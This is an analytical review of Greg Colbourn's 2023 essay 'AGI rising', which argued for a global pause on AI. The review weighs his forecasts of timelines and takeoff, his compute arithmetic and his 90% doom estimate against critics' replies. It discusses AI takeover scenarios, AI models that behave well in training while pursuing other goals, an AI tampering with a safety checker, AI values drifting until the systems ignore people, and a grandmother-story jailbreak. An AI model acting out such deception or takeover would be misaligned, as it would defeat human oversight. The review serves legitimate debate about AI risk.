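# Greg Colbourn's 2023 essay "AGI rising" and its case for a global pause on advanced AI

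## The essay, its author and the spring of 2023

Greg Colbourn's *AGI rising* is an essay on the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Colbourn posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 May 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant an AI able to do any task a human can and much more, was months or a few years away. He also argued that AGI would probably kill everyone if it were built while nobody knew how to make it reliably pursue what people want it to pursue, a problem researchers call alignment. He proposed an enforced worldwide halt to the training of more powerful models.

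The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. LessWrong, where Colbourn reposted the essay on 3 May, is a related site devoted to clear reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, founded it in 2009, and much of the early writing on alignment appeared there. Readers of both sites vote posts up or down, which largely determines how prominently they appear. Colbourn could assume that most of these readers already took the danger from AI seriously. He disagreed with them about how large it was, how soon it would arrive, and whether to campaign in public about it.

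### Colbourn before May 2023

Colbourn came to the subject as an organiser and funder. He has been on the EA Forum since 2014, according to his profile page, and is best known there for the EA Hotel. In his 2018 launch post, *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*, he said he had bought a 17-bedroom hotel in Blackpool, a faded seaside resort in the north of England, for £130,000. People doing useful work could live there free for up to two years, at a cost he put as low as £5,700 per person per year. He had mixed feelings about residents who might waste their time, since he had procrastinated through most of his own PhD, reading LessWrong and looking into 3D printing, which later became his business. But he also thought the hotel would need a way to remove people who achieved very little. The money for the hotel came from cryptocurrency, according to *EA Hotel Fundraiser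 1*, the first post in its donation appeal. The hotel is now a nonprofit, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR). In November 2025, *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (CEEALAR, Ujvari and EP, 2025) put its capacity at about 20 researchers and entrepreneurs at a time.

Between November 2021 and November 2022, before he called for a moratorium, Colbourn drafted a proposal to pay for a solution to alignment. He eventually published it as a record of an idea that events had overtaken, in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023). He suggested paying people like the mathematician Terence Tao perhaps $5 million for a year's work on the problem, through a prestigious fellowship. He included Yudkowsky's objection that geniuses from other fields would probably not know where the real difficulties lay, and that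 the funders could not tell their good work from their bad. Colbourn replied that somebody should at least run the experiment, and he offered to contribute a significant part of his own wealth.

He was about to post the proposal when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. Talk of huge salaries then seemed tasteless. He finally posted it on 30 March 2023, a month before the essay. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out by then, and he wrote in a covering note that it was too late for the fellowship to be the best option and that the priority was now a global moratorium. He added a day later that he had already privately approached many people who might have run the scheme, but none had taken it on. A footnote in *AGI rising* describes a "Manhattan Project" for alignment as the previous year's best plan.

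### March to May 2023

The events behind the essay began on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Later that month, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on their early experiments with the model. Colbourn echoed the title in his opening paragraph, describing GPT-4 as roughly human-level at language and "showing sparks of AGI".

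OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), published on 23 March, announced tools that would let ChatGPT fetch current information, run computations and use other companies' services. Hobbyists soon began experimenting with AutoGPT, an open-source program that has GPT-4 break a goal into steps and then prompt itself through them. Colbourn worried that these tools turned a system that answers questions into one that acts, even though they didn't make the underlying model more intelligent. He quoted four precautions from the physicist Max Tegmark, all of which Tegmark said the industry had broken: do not teach an AI to code, do not connect it to the internet, do not give it a public interface for other programs to call, and do not start an arms race.

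Two public appeals then appeared on 29 March. One was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. (The institute's page is dated 22 March, but Yudkowsky wrote on the 29th that the letter had come out that day.) The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They wanted the time spent on shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and they wanted regulators to track large concentrations of compute. Compute is the calculation that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP); the speed of a computer cluster is rated in FLOP per second. Colbourn signed on the first day, when Fortune (2023) reported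 more than 1,100 signatures. The institute's count later passed 31,000. Fortune also pointed out that the signatories had not explained how anyone would verify a pause.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. In an article for TIME, he called the pause better than nothing but far too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Engineers normally learn from failures, but he argued that nobody would survive this one to learn from it, and that making such a system safe could reasonably take 30 years or more. He therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armies. He also wanted a ceiling on training compute that would come down as algorithms improved, and a readiness to destroy a rogue data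 centre by airstrike.

Colbourn called this article a watershed, mainly because it was so blunt and appeared in a mass-market magazine. Yudkowsky's regular readers had met most of its content before, but for years people who expected extinction had softened the message for outsiders, partly from fear of looking like cranks. "It was finally okay to just say, in public, what you really thought", Colbourn wrote, adding that he had cried. Under the EA Forum copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter noted that it had come up at a White House press briefing and compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which astronomers fail to get anyone to act on an approaching comet. Colbourn drew the same comparison in his essay. Another commenter on that page was dismayed that so prominent a member of the movement was asking governments to commit in advance to strikes,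 even on nuclear powers.

Colbourn was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. In a note added two days after the article appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt his proposal and that he expected everyone to die. Colbourn disliked that fatalism and wrote *AGI rising* on the assumption that a mass campaign might still work.

At the start of May, while Colbourn was writing the essay, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to warn about the technology. Colbourn had just drafted a footnote urging somebody senior at an AI company to quit publicly, and he added an update. Senior British members of parliament also called for a summit on AI that week. He took both events as signs of momentum.

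### The text and its versions

Colbourn wrote *AGI rising* in two days, and it reads as though it was written quickly. He had tried out many of the points on Twitter over the previous couple of weeks, and he allowed about two more days for one round of comments from friends. He warned at the top that the post was "unapologetically alarmist because the situation is highly alarming". Several sections end with the same slogan demanding an immediate global moratorium. Colbourn uses jokes and film references throughout, and he admits in a footnote that the jokes are a way of coping with fear.

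The essay has five parts. Colbourn first claims that the world has entered a period of acute risk, and gives a short sequence of steps from GPT-4 to human loss of control. He then argues that doom is the default outcome of AGI, leaving much of the detail to a companion post on the probability of catastrophe. The third part covers growing public awareness, and the fourth sets out what governments would have to do. The fifth is a long list of actions readers could take, from talking to neighbours to selling assets to fund the campaign, as Colbourn himself was doing.

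Much of the essay's substance is in its 62 footnotes, including Colbourn's arithmetic on computing power and data and his own estimate of the chance of doom, about 90%. The main text commits him only to something between 50% and 100%. He left this material in the notes partly out of haste and partly on principle, since he advises readers not to hedge by default when they talk about the danger, and to keep their caveats for footnotes or for when somebody asks. That may be sound advice for a campaigner, but it makes the essay harder to assess, because a reader who skips the notes gets the conclusions without the numbers or the qualifications.

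Colbourn kept revising the essay after publication. On 4 May he added two suggestions from a commenter: that technically skilled people should draft workable rules for a pause (he knew of basically one paper on the subject), and that others should found institutes to inform the public debate. On 31 May he entered an expanded version in the AI Worldviews Contest, which closed that day. The contest was run by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving.

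"AGI rising" was an odd fit for the Open Philanthropy (2023) contest, which asked for essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. Colbourn had written about both, and also about policy, which was not on the list. The judges gave two thirds of the marks for considerations that changed their beliefs and one third for clarifying concepts. Their estimates ran from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Colbourn's estimate on the second was well outside that range, and he expected AGI within a few years, while most of the judges doubted it would arrive within twenty.

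Colbourn was not among the six winners, chosen from 135 submissions, that Schukraft (2023) named on 30 September 2023 in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. At least four of the six winning titles suggest views opposed to his. One joint first prize went to an argument that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years, and a second-place prize went to an essay that put the chance of an AI learning by default to deceive its trainers below 1%. The result is weak evidence about who was right, because Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning entries and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen others. The contest also rewarded novelty, and Colbourn had mostly collected arguments the judges would have known and made them more forcefully than their authors had.

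### The argument in three premises

Colbourn gave the shortest statement of his case in an exchange under the LessWrong copy of the essay. A commenter complained that he had linked to many arguments but developed almost none, and called the result a "gish gallop", the debating trick of making more claims than an opponent has time to answer. The commenter thought a proper reply would take 50 times the space. Colbourn answered that he was making only three arguments: AGI is near; alignment is not ready, so the probability of doom given AGI is high; and AGI is dangerous. He concluded from these that the world needs a global moratorium as soon as possible. The commenter still thought he should have kept his few strongest points and dropped the rest. Colbourn replied that every passage answered an objection somebody had raised with him in recent weeks, and that he was sincerely looking for a rebuttal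 that would make him less gloomy.

"AGI is near" is a claim about timelines, the field's word for forecasts of when AGI will exist. Whether it is true depends a good deal on how AGI is defined. Colbourn's AGI can do anything a human can. He also quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a lower bar because it excludes unpaid tasks and a good part of paid work. Open Philanthropy's definition required AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, so a capable machine that was too expensive to employ would not count. Colbourn also uses his own term loosely. His summary opens by saying that AGI is "basically here", yet the moratorium is meant to stop it from arriving. A charitable reading is that he thought the main components existed and that only money and the work of combining them were still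 needed.

The other two premises depend on each other, because an AI system threatens everyone only if it is both unaligned and too powerful for people to correct or switch off. The essay connects them through takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In a slow takeoff, lasting years or decades, researchers could find and fix faults in weaker systems before building stronger ones. Colbourn expected a fast takeoff, in which AI improves AI over weeks and then days, and alignment research, already years behind, does not catch up.

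Even if all three premises are true, they are not quite enough to establish the conclusion. Colbourn also needs to show that governments could impose and maintain a worldwide halt, and that campaigning for one is a better use of scarce effort than alternatives such as making the AI that is coming anyway somewhat less dangerous. He argues for the first in the essay, with comparisons to uranium controls and Covid lockdowns, and mostly assumes the second. He included neither in the summary he gave his critic.

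## The forecast of uncontrollable AI within months

Colbourn's argument that AGI is near centres on a short sequence of events, which he calls a recipe for human extinction. He labels the generation of models after GPT-4 NextAI, and its successors NextAI2, NextAI3 and so on. In *AGI rising* the recipe has four steps:

1. Academics use GPT-4 to find more efficient ways of building AI, which leads to NextAI. Or Google DeepMind just builds NextAI anyway.
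2. Enthusiasts combine NextAI with planning software, plugins, AutoGPT and better algorithms, and get NextAI2 soon afterwards, perhaps within weeks.
3. NextAI2 produces NextAI3 in days, and NextAI3 produces NextAI4 in hours. By this point machines alone are steering the work.
4. Nobody has solved alignment in time, so humanity loses control and dies.

The claim that Google could build NextAI needed little argument. Colbourn guessed that the company was already training such a model. At the end of May, the chip analyst Dylan Patel told AIwire (2023) that Google was probably training its Gemini model on its own chips, and that the training might take less than a year.

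Colbourn argues for the jump to NextAI2 by comparing a language model to "System 1", the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thought. Planners and plugins, he says, add "System 2", which is slow and deliberate. Together they make an agent, and there may be no further secret ingredient to discover. If the agent and its human helpers need more computing power, they can hack into it or raise the money, as crypto projects do. This might explain how NextAI becomes more useful. But Colbourn defines NextAI2 as a new foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that has to be trained, and he puts GPT-4's training time at four to seven months. He doesn't explain how NextAI2 could be trained in weeks.

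Colbourn offers no argument for the days and hours that follow. He does address the worry that an AI would need many rounds of trial and error to get anything done in the physical world. He replies that people have managed it, and that an AI could do it quickly by hacking machinery and weapons, persuading people, or using robotics and biotechnology. The human example shows that it is possible, but is little evidence of how fast an AI could do it.

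Colbourn ends by asking how much readers would bet against the first step, another generation of models. That is an odd step to choose, because it was the safest prediction in the recipe. His critics objected to the later steps, and hardly any disputed this one.

### What the compute arithmetic shows

Colbourn gives more attention to whether there is enough computing power. He takes GPT-4's training run to be about 10^25 FLOP over roughly 10^7 seconds (a little under four months), which gives 10^18 FLOP per second, the working speed of a large cluster in 2023. If the run cost about $100 million, then $10 billion would buy a cluster 100 times as fast, running at 10^20 FLOP per second. Google and Microsoft were each worth $1 trillion to $2 trillion, and Microsoft had spent $25 billion on research and development the year before. Colbourn concludes that the world was already in a hardware overhang,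 meaning that far more computing power was available than the largest training run had used.

The figure of $10 billion for 100 times GPT-4 assumes that GPT-4 cost $100 million. A commenter on the EA Forum found that reasonable, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had answered "more" when asked whether GPT-4 cost $100 million, while Google's PaLM model seemed to have cost only $9 million to $23 million. Colbourn had seen an estimate of $40 million from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, and at that price $10 billion would buy more. By a rough estimate on LessWrong, renting machines for GPT-4's final training run might cost $100 million, but building the supercomputer as well would bring the total to about $600 million. On that basis, 100 times GPT-4 would cost something like $60 billion. Outsiders could not settle the question because OpenAI and Google do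 not disclose precise training costs (Meyer, 2024).

The same commenter had also written AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023). It estimated the world's stock of suitable chips, mainly graphics processors (GPUs) plus TPUs, which Google designs for machine learning. The best guess was about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, with a range from 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21. Colbourn's $10 billion cluster would therefore take up about 2.5% of world capacity, or from 1.3% to 7% across the range. The commenter, starting from PaLM, put the share at more than 1% and warned that an order that large might push up prices. Colbourn replied that 1% seemed well within reach for the biggest companies.

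It is probably harder than that. In December 2024, AI Impacts cautioned that the figures are likely based on the chips' maximum performance, which they rarely reach in practice. The total also seems to include graphics chips inside consumer devices, which nobody can gather into a data centre. Colbourn's footnotes put Nvidia's AI chip sales at $3.6 billion a year in late 2022, so $10 billion would be nearly three years' supply. If that was really a quarterly figure, which seems likelier, $10 billion would be about eight months' supply. A rich company could buy that many chips, but it would take longer than a few weeks.

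There is a further problem that the commenters did not raise. A cluster 100 times faster can train a model 100 times larger in the same four months, or a model the size of GPT-4 in a little over a day, but it cannot do both. For each generation to be much larger than the last and also arrive in days, either the hardware has to grow enormously again or the algorithms have to become far more efficient almost at once. The calculation therefore supports a bigger successor to GPT-4, but the accelerating part of the recipe depends entirely on software.

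### Phone calls as training data

Colbourn's more eccentric answer to a shortage of text is to record words through Android phones. There are about three billion of these phones, and he assumes that each could record 3,300 words a day, for a total of about 10 trillion. A hundred days of recording would give a quadrillion words, which he says is about 1,000 times what GPT-4 was trained on. He thinks few people would opt out if Google put the recording in its standard terms. He also suggests using video cameras, sensors and synthetic (computer-generated) data.

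Colbourn's multiplication is right, and he concedes that recorded talk may be of lower quality than written text. A commenter named Magnus doubted that phone conversations or video would do much to improve a model's ability to write code, which matters far more to a takeoff than conversational skill does. Colbourn asked whether Magnus distrusted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had said in an interview that the data situation looked pretty good. Magnus replied by asking what there was plenty more data for. One could as easily ask why Colbourn didn't trust Epoch, whose projections showed high-quality text running out.

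Colbourn made stronger arguments than the one about phones later in the thread. He noted that Epoch, which had projected that high-quality text might soon run out, put only a 20% chance on a lack of data significantly slowing the growth of training by 2040. He also pointed out that specialised AI can produce expert material in its own field, as a chess program can play endless games for another model to train on. In the October sequel he added that people reach human-level performance on a fraction of the data, so it must be possible. These arguments make it unlikely that a lack of data will bring progress to a halt, but none of them shows that more data of any kind is enough to produce an AI researcher.

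### From a bigger model to a takeoff

Magnus objected mainly to the prediction of a takeoff, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability. Companies might well be able to afford the next generation of models, but Magnus called it an unargued assumption that those models would set off such a rise. Hardware progress had slowed on several measures, and better software alone did not seem enough to cause a takeoff.

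Colbourn replied that the burden of proof should fall on people willing to gamble on systems 100 times larger, given the jumps from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He wrote that he was really only saying the risk was too high for comfort. Magnus agreed, but pointed out that this was different from claiming that a fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. This seems to me the most important exchange about the forecast, because Colbourn conceded a lot in it. A 10% chance of a takeoff might be reason enough for drastic precautions, but it would not justify telling readers that one was "playing out along the mainline".

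He also made a smaller concession, moving a sentence to a footnote after another commenter criticised it. The sentence answered worries about compute by saying that physics allows computers vastly more powerful than today's. The commenter said this hurt the sound point about hardware overhang, and compared it to an iron-age armourer worrying about the ultimate limits of tensile strength.

On LessWrong, a user called 1a3orn, who had accused Colbourn of a gish gallop, picked his sentence about reckless academics using GPT-4 to reach NextAI and followed its links to two papers. In one, researchers used GPT-4 for neural architecture search, the automated search for better network designs. They tested it on small sets of images because searching at full scale would cost too much, and 1a3orn judged that GPT-4 did about as well as existing methods. The other paper combined GPT-4 with a classical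 planning program to solve problems such as rearranging piles of blocks on a table. AI programs have handled problems of that sort since the 1970s, but even "unload my car, don't break anything" is too vague a goal for them, and taking over the world is vaguer still.

Colbourn told 1a3orn that the danger lay in what people might do a few months later. He described the search paper as a proof of concept and asked what would happen when somebody scaled it up. "Probably nothing, honestly", 1a3orn answered, adding that the differences between techniques on that benchmark looked like noise. Colbourn replied that the researchers had not been trying to beat the best existing result.

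1a3orn was clearly right about the papers. Neither is evidence that GPT-4 could speed up the design of large language models. Colbourn's underlying hunch, that language models would soon do useful AI research, was a separate claim, but the weak citations made it easy to dismiss. 1a3orn had warned him that a reader who finds one poor argument assumes the others are just as poor.

### The forecast against the record to December 2026

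Colbourn made several predictions that are easy to run together, and they have fared differently.

The "matter of months" in his summary was a deadline for action. He thought that without enforced limits on compute and data by then, humanity would no longer have a strong chance of surviving. More than three and a half years have passed, and governments have imposed no such limits. He could say the chance has already gone, so this doesn't refute him, but it also makes the claim close to untestable. He has not treated the deadline as final, since in January 2026 he was still calling for a global pause, arguing that there might be only 18 months left.

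In a Facebook post that he copied into a footnote, Colbourn wrote that without a pause "we're basically done for in the next 2-5 years". Counting from the spring of 2023, that means between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2028. A little over half of that period has passed without a catastrophe, so he has been wrong about the early part but could still be right about the rest.

Colbourn was wrong to forecast only weeks between generations of AI. NextAI arrived, and enthusiasts gave it plugins and planners, but the generations did not start to follow one another in days. In March 2025, Colbourn commented on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. He asked why they did not expect GPT-5 to match a human researcher, and the reply was that it wouldn't be that good. By then, two years had passed since GPT-4, and GPT-5 had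 still not been released. Companies release interim versions more often, but people still decide what to train and when.

In a 2023 comment under the essay, Colbourn raised his estimate of the compute already within reach by a factor of ten and said that this made AGI possible that same year. Then, on 12 October, Colbourn (2023) gave a timetable in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, using effective FLOP, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra compute, so that a method needing half the calculation doubles the total. Using Epoch's trends, he multiplied yearly growth factors of 4.2 for compute and 2.5 for algorithms to get 10.5 a year. Starting from 10^25 in 2022, that rate gives about 10^28 in 2025 and about 10^31 in 2028. He thought there was "probably AGI" somewhere in this range.

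Only the factor of 4.2 represents physical computing power, so the timetable called for a 2025 training run of roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 74 times GPT-4's. That was a fairly reasonable extrapolation. Scott Alexander's blog post *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* gives rough training costs of $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4, and passes on a very unreliable guess of $2.5 billion for GPT-5. Outsiders can only estimate whether any training run reached the required size by 2025, because there are no published figures for the leading models.

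The link from compute to AGI is weaker. Colbourn took both ends of his range from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much training compute a human-level AI might need under several hypotheses about the brain and learning. He used two of the hypotheses that required less compute. By his own account, AGI had not arrived by the start of 2026, so either training compute fell short of 10^28 in 2025 or 10^28 was not enough. The forecast for the upper end of the range remains open until 2028.

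He also headed that part of the sequel "There are no bottlenecks", a claim that has aged badly. In PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under-appreciated, says Google AI Studio lead*, the Google manager guessed that the gap between supply and demand was widening by a single-digit percentage every day. TSMC, which makes at least 90% of the most advanced chips, looked close to full capacity, and memory was also scarce. Such shortages have not stopped AI from growing, but they limit how suddenly it can grow, and the recipe depends on sudden growth.

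### "10% chance by year X"

Colbourn (2026) put the forecast differently in *AI Risk timelines*, an update of a post he wrote in 2022. He argued that people should stop quoting the year by which AGI is 50% likely and instead quote the year by which it is 10% likely. Because everyone's life is at stake, he thought, the 10% date is the real deadline for a treaty. He put that date at 2026, based on a page that combines forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. He compared this with a forecast by astronomers that aliens had a one-in-ten chance of arriving within the year, which he thought people would take far more seriously than they take AI.

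This is sensible advice about planning, and it addresses much of Magnus's complaint because it no longer requires a fast takeoff to be the most likely outcome. It also makes the forecast harder to fault, since a 10% forecast leaves a 90% chance that nothing happens in 2026. One commenter thought the chance was lower than 10%. Another put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at less than 1 in 10,000, which looks far more overconfident than anything in Colbourn's post.

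A commenter called fergusq challenged the forecast. One of the Metaculus questions behind it counts an AI as "weak AGI" if a single system can pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old video game called Montezuma's Revenge. None of these abilities is dangerous. Colbourn admitted he had left out a step and added to the post that such a system could automate AI development and so improve itself into something lethal. But fergusq replied that somebody could train one network on those four tasks without making it good at anything else, including AI research. Colbourn agreed but noted that nobody seemed to be doing this. fergusq said that Colbourn should look for forecasts of automated research if that was what worried him.

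Colbourn had named that threshold the "Ilya Threshold", after Ilya Sutskever, in October 2023. An AI reaches it when it is as good at AI engineering as a top engineer and can be used to speed up the development of its successors. The threshold is a better test of his worldview than any definition of AGI, and it is the part of his case that events have supported most.

AI has taken on programming work later than enthusiasts predicted. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. The sceptical post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* noted that nothing close to this had happened by September, and that Amodei then said it was true on many teams but not everywhere. It also noted that forecasters had pushed back their dates for AGI, from 2030 to 2033 on Metaculus. By December 2026, however, AI was writing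 most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research, and models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is far from producing new generations of AI in days, but it is much closer to what Colbourn was worried about than to "probably nothing".

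## The claim that AGI would probably end in extinction

Colbourn also has to argue that AGI would probably destroy humanity once somebody built it, since an AI that can do a top engineer's job wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. He makes this argument mainly in the companion post to his essay. He puts P(doom|AGI), the probability of doom given that AGI exists, at about 90%.

Colbourn uses "doom" to mean more than extinction. He borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the loss of most of humanity's potential, with very little remaining. He says he mostly pictures everyone being killed, but that readers who find that far-fetched can think instead of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people and ends civilisation. In the comments he also applied the word to a world in which most humans no longer exist and computer copies of a few very productive ones do the work.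 A reader could reasonably give these outcomes quite different probabilities.

### Four unsolved problems

Colbourn divides the work of making AGI safe into four problems:

- Outer alignment: choosing a training goal that captures what people want. A model rewarded for pleasing its users may learn to flatter them.
- Inner alignment: getting the AI to adopt that goal. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well in training while it pursues something else.
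- Misuse: stopping people from using the AI to cause a catastrophe. An AI that obeys everyone will also obey somebody who wants to start a plague.
- Coordination among many actors: preventing companies, states and their AIs from competing their way to disaster, even if each AI does what its owner asks.

Colbourn says that any approach that shows promise on one or two of these leaves the others unsolved. He thinks partial solutions are nearly useless against a superhuman AI, because it would find whatever gap remained. He calls this applying a "security mindset", the habit among computer-security engineers of assuming that an attacker will find every flaw.

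Colbourn's evidence is the state of the art in 2023. OpenAI had announced a 29% improvement, which he took as a measure of alignment and considered hopeless because alignment had to be perfect. Users had also found that GPT-4 would give instructions for making napalm if they asked for them as a grandmother's bedtime story. He argued that this seemed funny only because the model couldn't make napalm itself.

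Colbourn was just as doubtful about having AI check AI. Tegmark had suggested using a simple proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to confirm that a superintelligent system's plans were safe. Colbourn asked what would stop the system from physically tampering with the checker's output. He also thought that having AIs do the alignment research would start an endless regress, since somebody must first align the AI that does the research. One commenter replied that an untrustworthy AI might still do useful work while it was too weak to rebel. The commenter agreed that this was not a safe plan, but thought it was one way people might survive.

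Colbourn considers survival of that kind very unlikely. In a footnote to *AGI rising*, he explains that the 10% chance of being fine consists almost entirely of exotic possibilities: that the world is a simulation, that moral truths exist and a superintelligence would discover them, or that the beings people meet under the drug DMT are real. He treats the failure of alignment research as almost certain, and lowers his estimate to 90% almost entirely because of these possibilities.

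### Multiplying toward safety or toward doom

An argument is disjunctive if any one of several failures would cause the outcome. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers have a 50% chance of solving each of the four problems in time, and that solving one doesn't change the odds of solving the others. The chance of solving all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. With a 90% chance on each, it rises to about 66%. To cut the risk to 10%, researchers would need about a 97% chance on each.

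The result depends heavily on the assumption that the four problems are independent. If a single breakthrough would solve all four, and none would be solved without it, the chance of safety in the first case would be 50%. The problems are presumably partly linked. A good understanding of how neural networks form goals might help with both outer and inner alignment, but would do much less about rival governments.

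In a report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe, each conditional on the steps before it. For example, people must be able to build such systems and have strong reasons to, and safe versions must be much harder to make. The commenter violet hour, who became Colbourn's main critic on this point, once made a rough three-step estimate of the same kind, with probabilities of 98%, 7% and 83%, which multiply to about 6%. The result is low almost entirely because of the 7%, and violet hour warned readers not to take the numbers seriously.

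Colbourn objected that Carlsmith assumes people are fine by default and then asks what has to go wrong. Yudkowsky has a related complaint that people who use long chains of probabilities don't raise the later numbers enough after supposing that the earlier steps have happened, and forget that other routes may lead to the same result. Both warnings are fair, but people can make the same mistakes with a list of things that must go right, since success on the first problem should raise the estimated chance of success on the second, and there may be more than one way to survive.

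Eleven days before the essay, Colbourn (2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, asked people who put existential risk at 1% to 10% what they expected to happen in the other 90% to 99% of cases. David Johnston answered by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions needed for safety, as Colbourn does. He put the chance that people would make at least a common-sense effort to control AI at 99%, the chance that this effort would be enough at 65%, and the chance that politics would then turn out all right at 70%. The product is 45%, to which he added something for worlds where the problem is harder and people try harder. This method therefore gives Colbourn's answer only if the probabilities are very low.

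Another commenter, JoshuaBlake, thought that most arguments for doom needed several hypotheses to all be true, and cited a median estimate of around 2% among AI experts. In the companion post, Colbourn cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with a reputation for moderation, whose estimate he put at about 50%, the top of the contest judges' range. People who have thought hard about the question disagree by a factor of ten or more, which is a reason to distrust any precise figure, including 90%.

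Some of the disagreement is about what counts as doom. Matthew Barnett put the chance of a sudden AI takeover that quickly kills everyone in single digits, but gave a higher figure for human extinction or loss of power from any cause. He expected gradual progress, wide-ranging regulation and mostly well-behaved AIs, which would end up running the world while humans retired in comfort. Colbourn later found that Barnett had already written a gloomier version of this scenario. It starts much the same way, but the AIs' values slowly drift until they stop listening to people. Barnett thought this somewhat likely, though below 50%. It requires neither deception nor any serious failure of alignment at the start. This supports Colbourn's claim that aligning each system isn't enough, though the catastrophe is much slower than the one he describes.

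### Does each failure mean doom?

violet hour read the companion post and asked what the separate routes to doom were supposed to be. For a disjunctive argument to work, Colbourn would have to take each problem in turn, suppose that researchers had solved the other three, and show that doom was still likely. violet hour thought he hadn't done this for any of the four.

To show how much such a case would require, violet hour adapted a remark by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. In this version, humanity is dead by 2070 if it has less than 20 years to prepare, alignment isn't "pretty easy", or researchers don't approach the problem seriously and competently. If alignment is pretty easy and the researchers are competent, extinction might still be likely with less than 20 years to prepare, but only under further assumptions, such as that AIs will by default care nothing for human survival and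 will pursue power on a grand scale. violet hour found it at least as plausible that an AI managing a company would keep trying to make it profitable without trying to seize the world to do so.

Colbourn called the 20 years in the example a red herring, since there might be only two, and asked whether the objection would still hold in that case. This is a decent reply to the example, because two years might be too short even for an easy problem, but it doesn't help with his own four problems. He asked whether it wasn't obvious that nobody had come close to solving any of those, and told violet hour to defeat every disjunct. But violet hour had never said the problems were solved. The question was whether leaving one unsolved would be fatal, and Colbourn assumed that it would.

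They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Colbourn had asked for "a detailed technical argument" for putting the risk at 10% or less, and suggested that low estimates came from ignorance, wishful thinking or a desire to sound respectable. violet hour called this an isolated demand for rigour, a standard of proof applied only to the other side, and said there was no detailed technical argument for a figure above 10% either. Colbourn replied that his post was only about a thousand words long and invited a rebuttal of the same length. violet hour was willing, but first wanted the argument laid out as premises and a conclusion.

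Colbourn conceded that, judging by the response, the post needed a rewrite, and he considered a less provocative title because he suspected people were voting it down unread. He had offered up to $1,000 for a convincing case for a low estimate, and promised the same sum to someone on Twitter for finishing a promising draft. Later in the thread, he said the bounty was still open because no rebuttal had satisfied him. He also entered the post, with a few additions and edits, in the Open Philanthropy contest, where it didn't win. Schukraft wrote that it was no surprise the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the contest sought challenges to the judges' views, though an estimate of 90% also challenged those views by being higher.

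violet hour had the better of this exchange. Colbourn's most defensible claim came out in a different conversation, when a commenter suggested he say only that nobody yet has a way to guarantee the safety of a particular AI. He agreed, and would have preferred "100% safe". That was true in 2023 and is still true, but it is a long way from a 90% chance of doom. To get there he needs the premise that anything less than perfect safety is fatal, and that premise, more than the number of unsolved problems, produces his estimate.

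### Whether training hits the target

Another commenter said that security engineers assume the worst in order to prevent it, but that assuming the worst is a bad way to estimate how likely it is. The commenter accepted that a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI would exploit any weakness, but said it didn't follow that every imperfect training method would produce a misaligned AI, or that companies would choose a method that did.

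Colbourn replied that an AI is misaligned by default, and that the goals people would want it to have are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. He borrowed a comparison from Yudkowsky, that a lottery ticket also has two outcomes but the odds aren't even. The commenter answered that developers aim for the goals people want rather than picking goals at random, and that early systems are too weak to kill anyone if developers miss. Colbourn said that the first truly powerful system had to be right on the first try, and that six months of work on GPT-4 hadn't fixed even a weak system.

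The lottery comparison fails because, as the commenter argued, the size of the target matters much less than how well people can aim. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 trained on people's ratings of its answers, followed instructions much better than the original, even for some kinds of request that were rare in its training.

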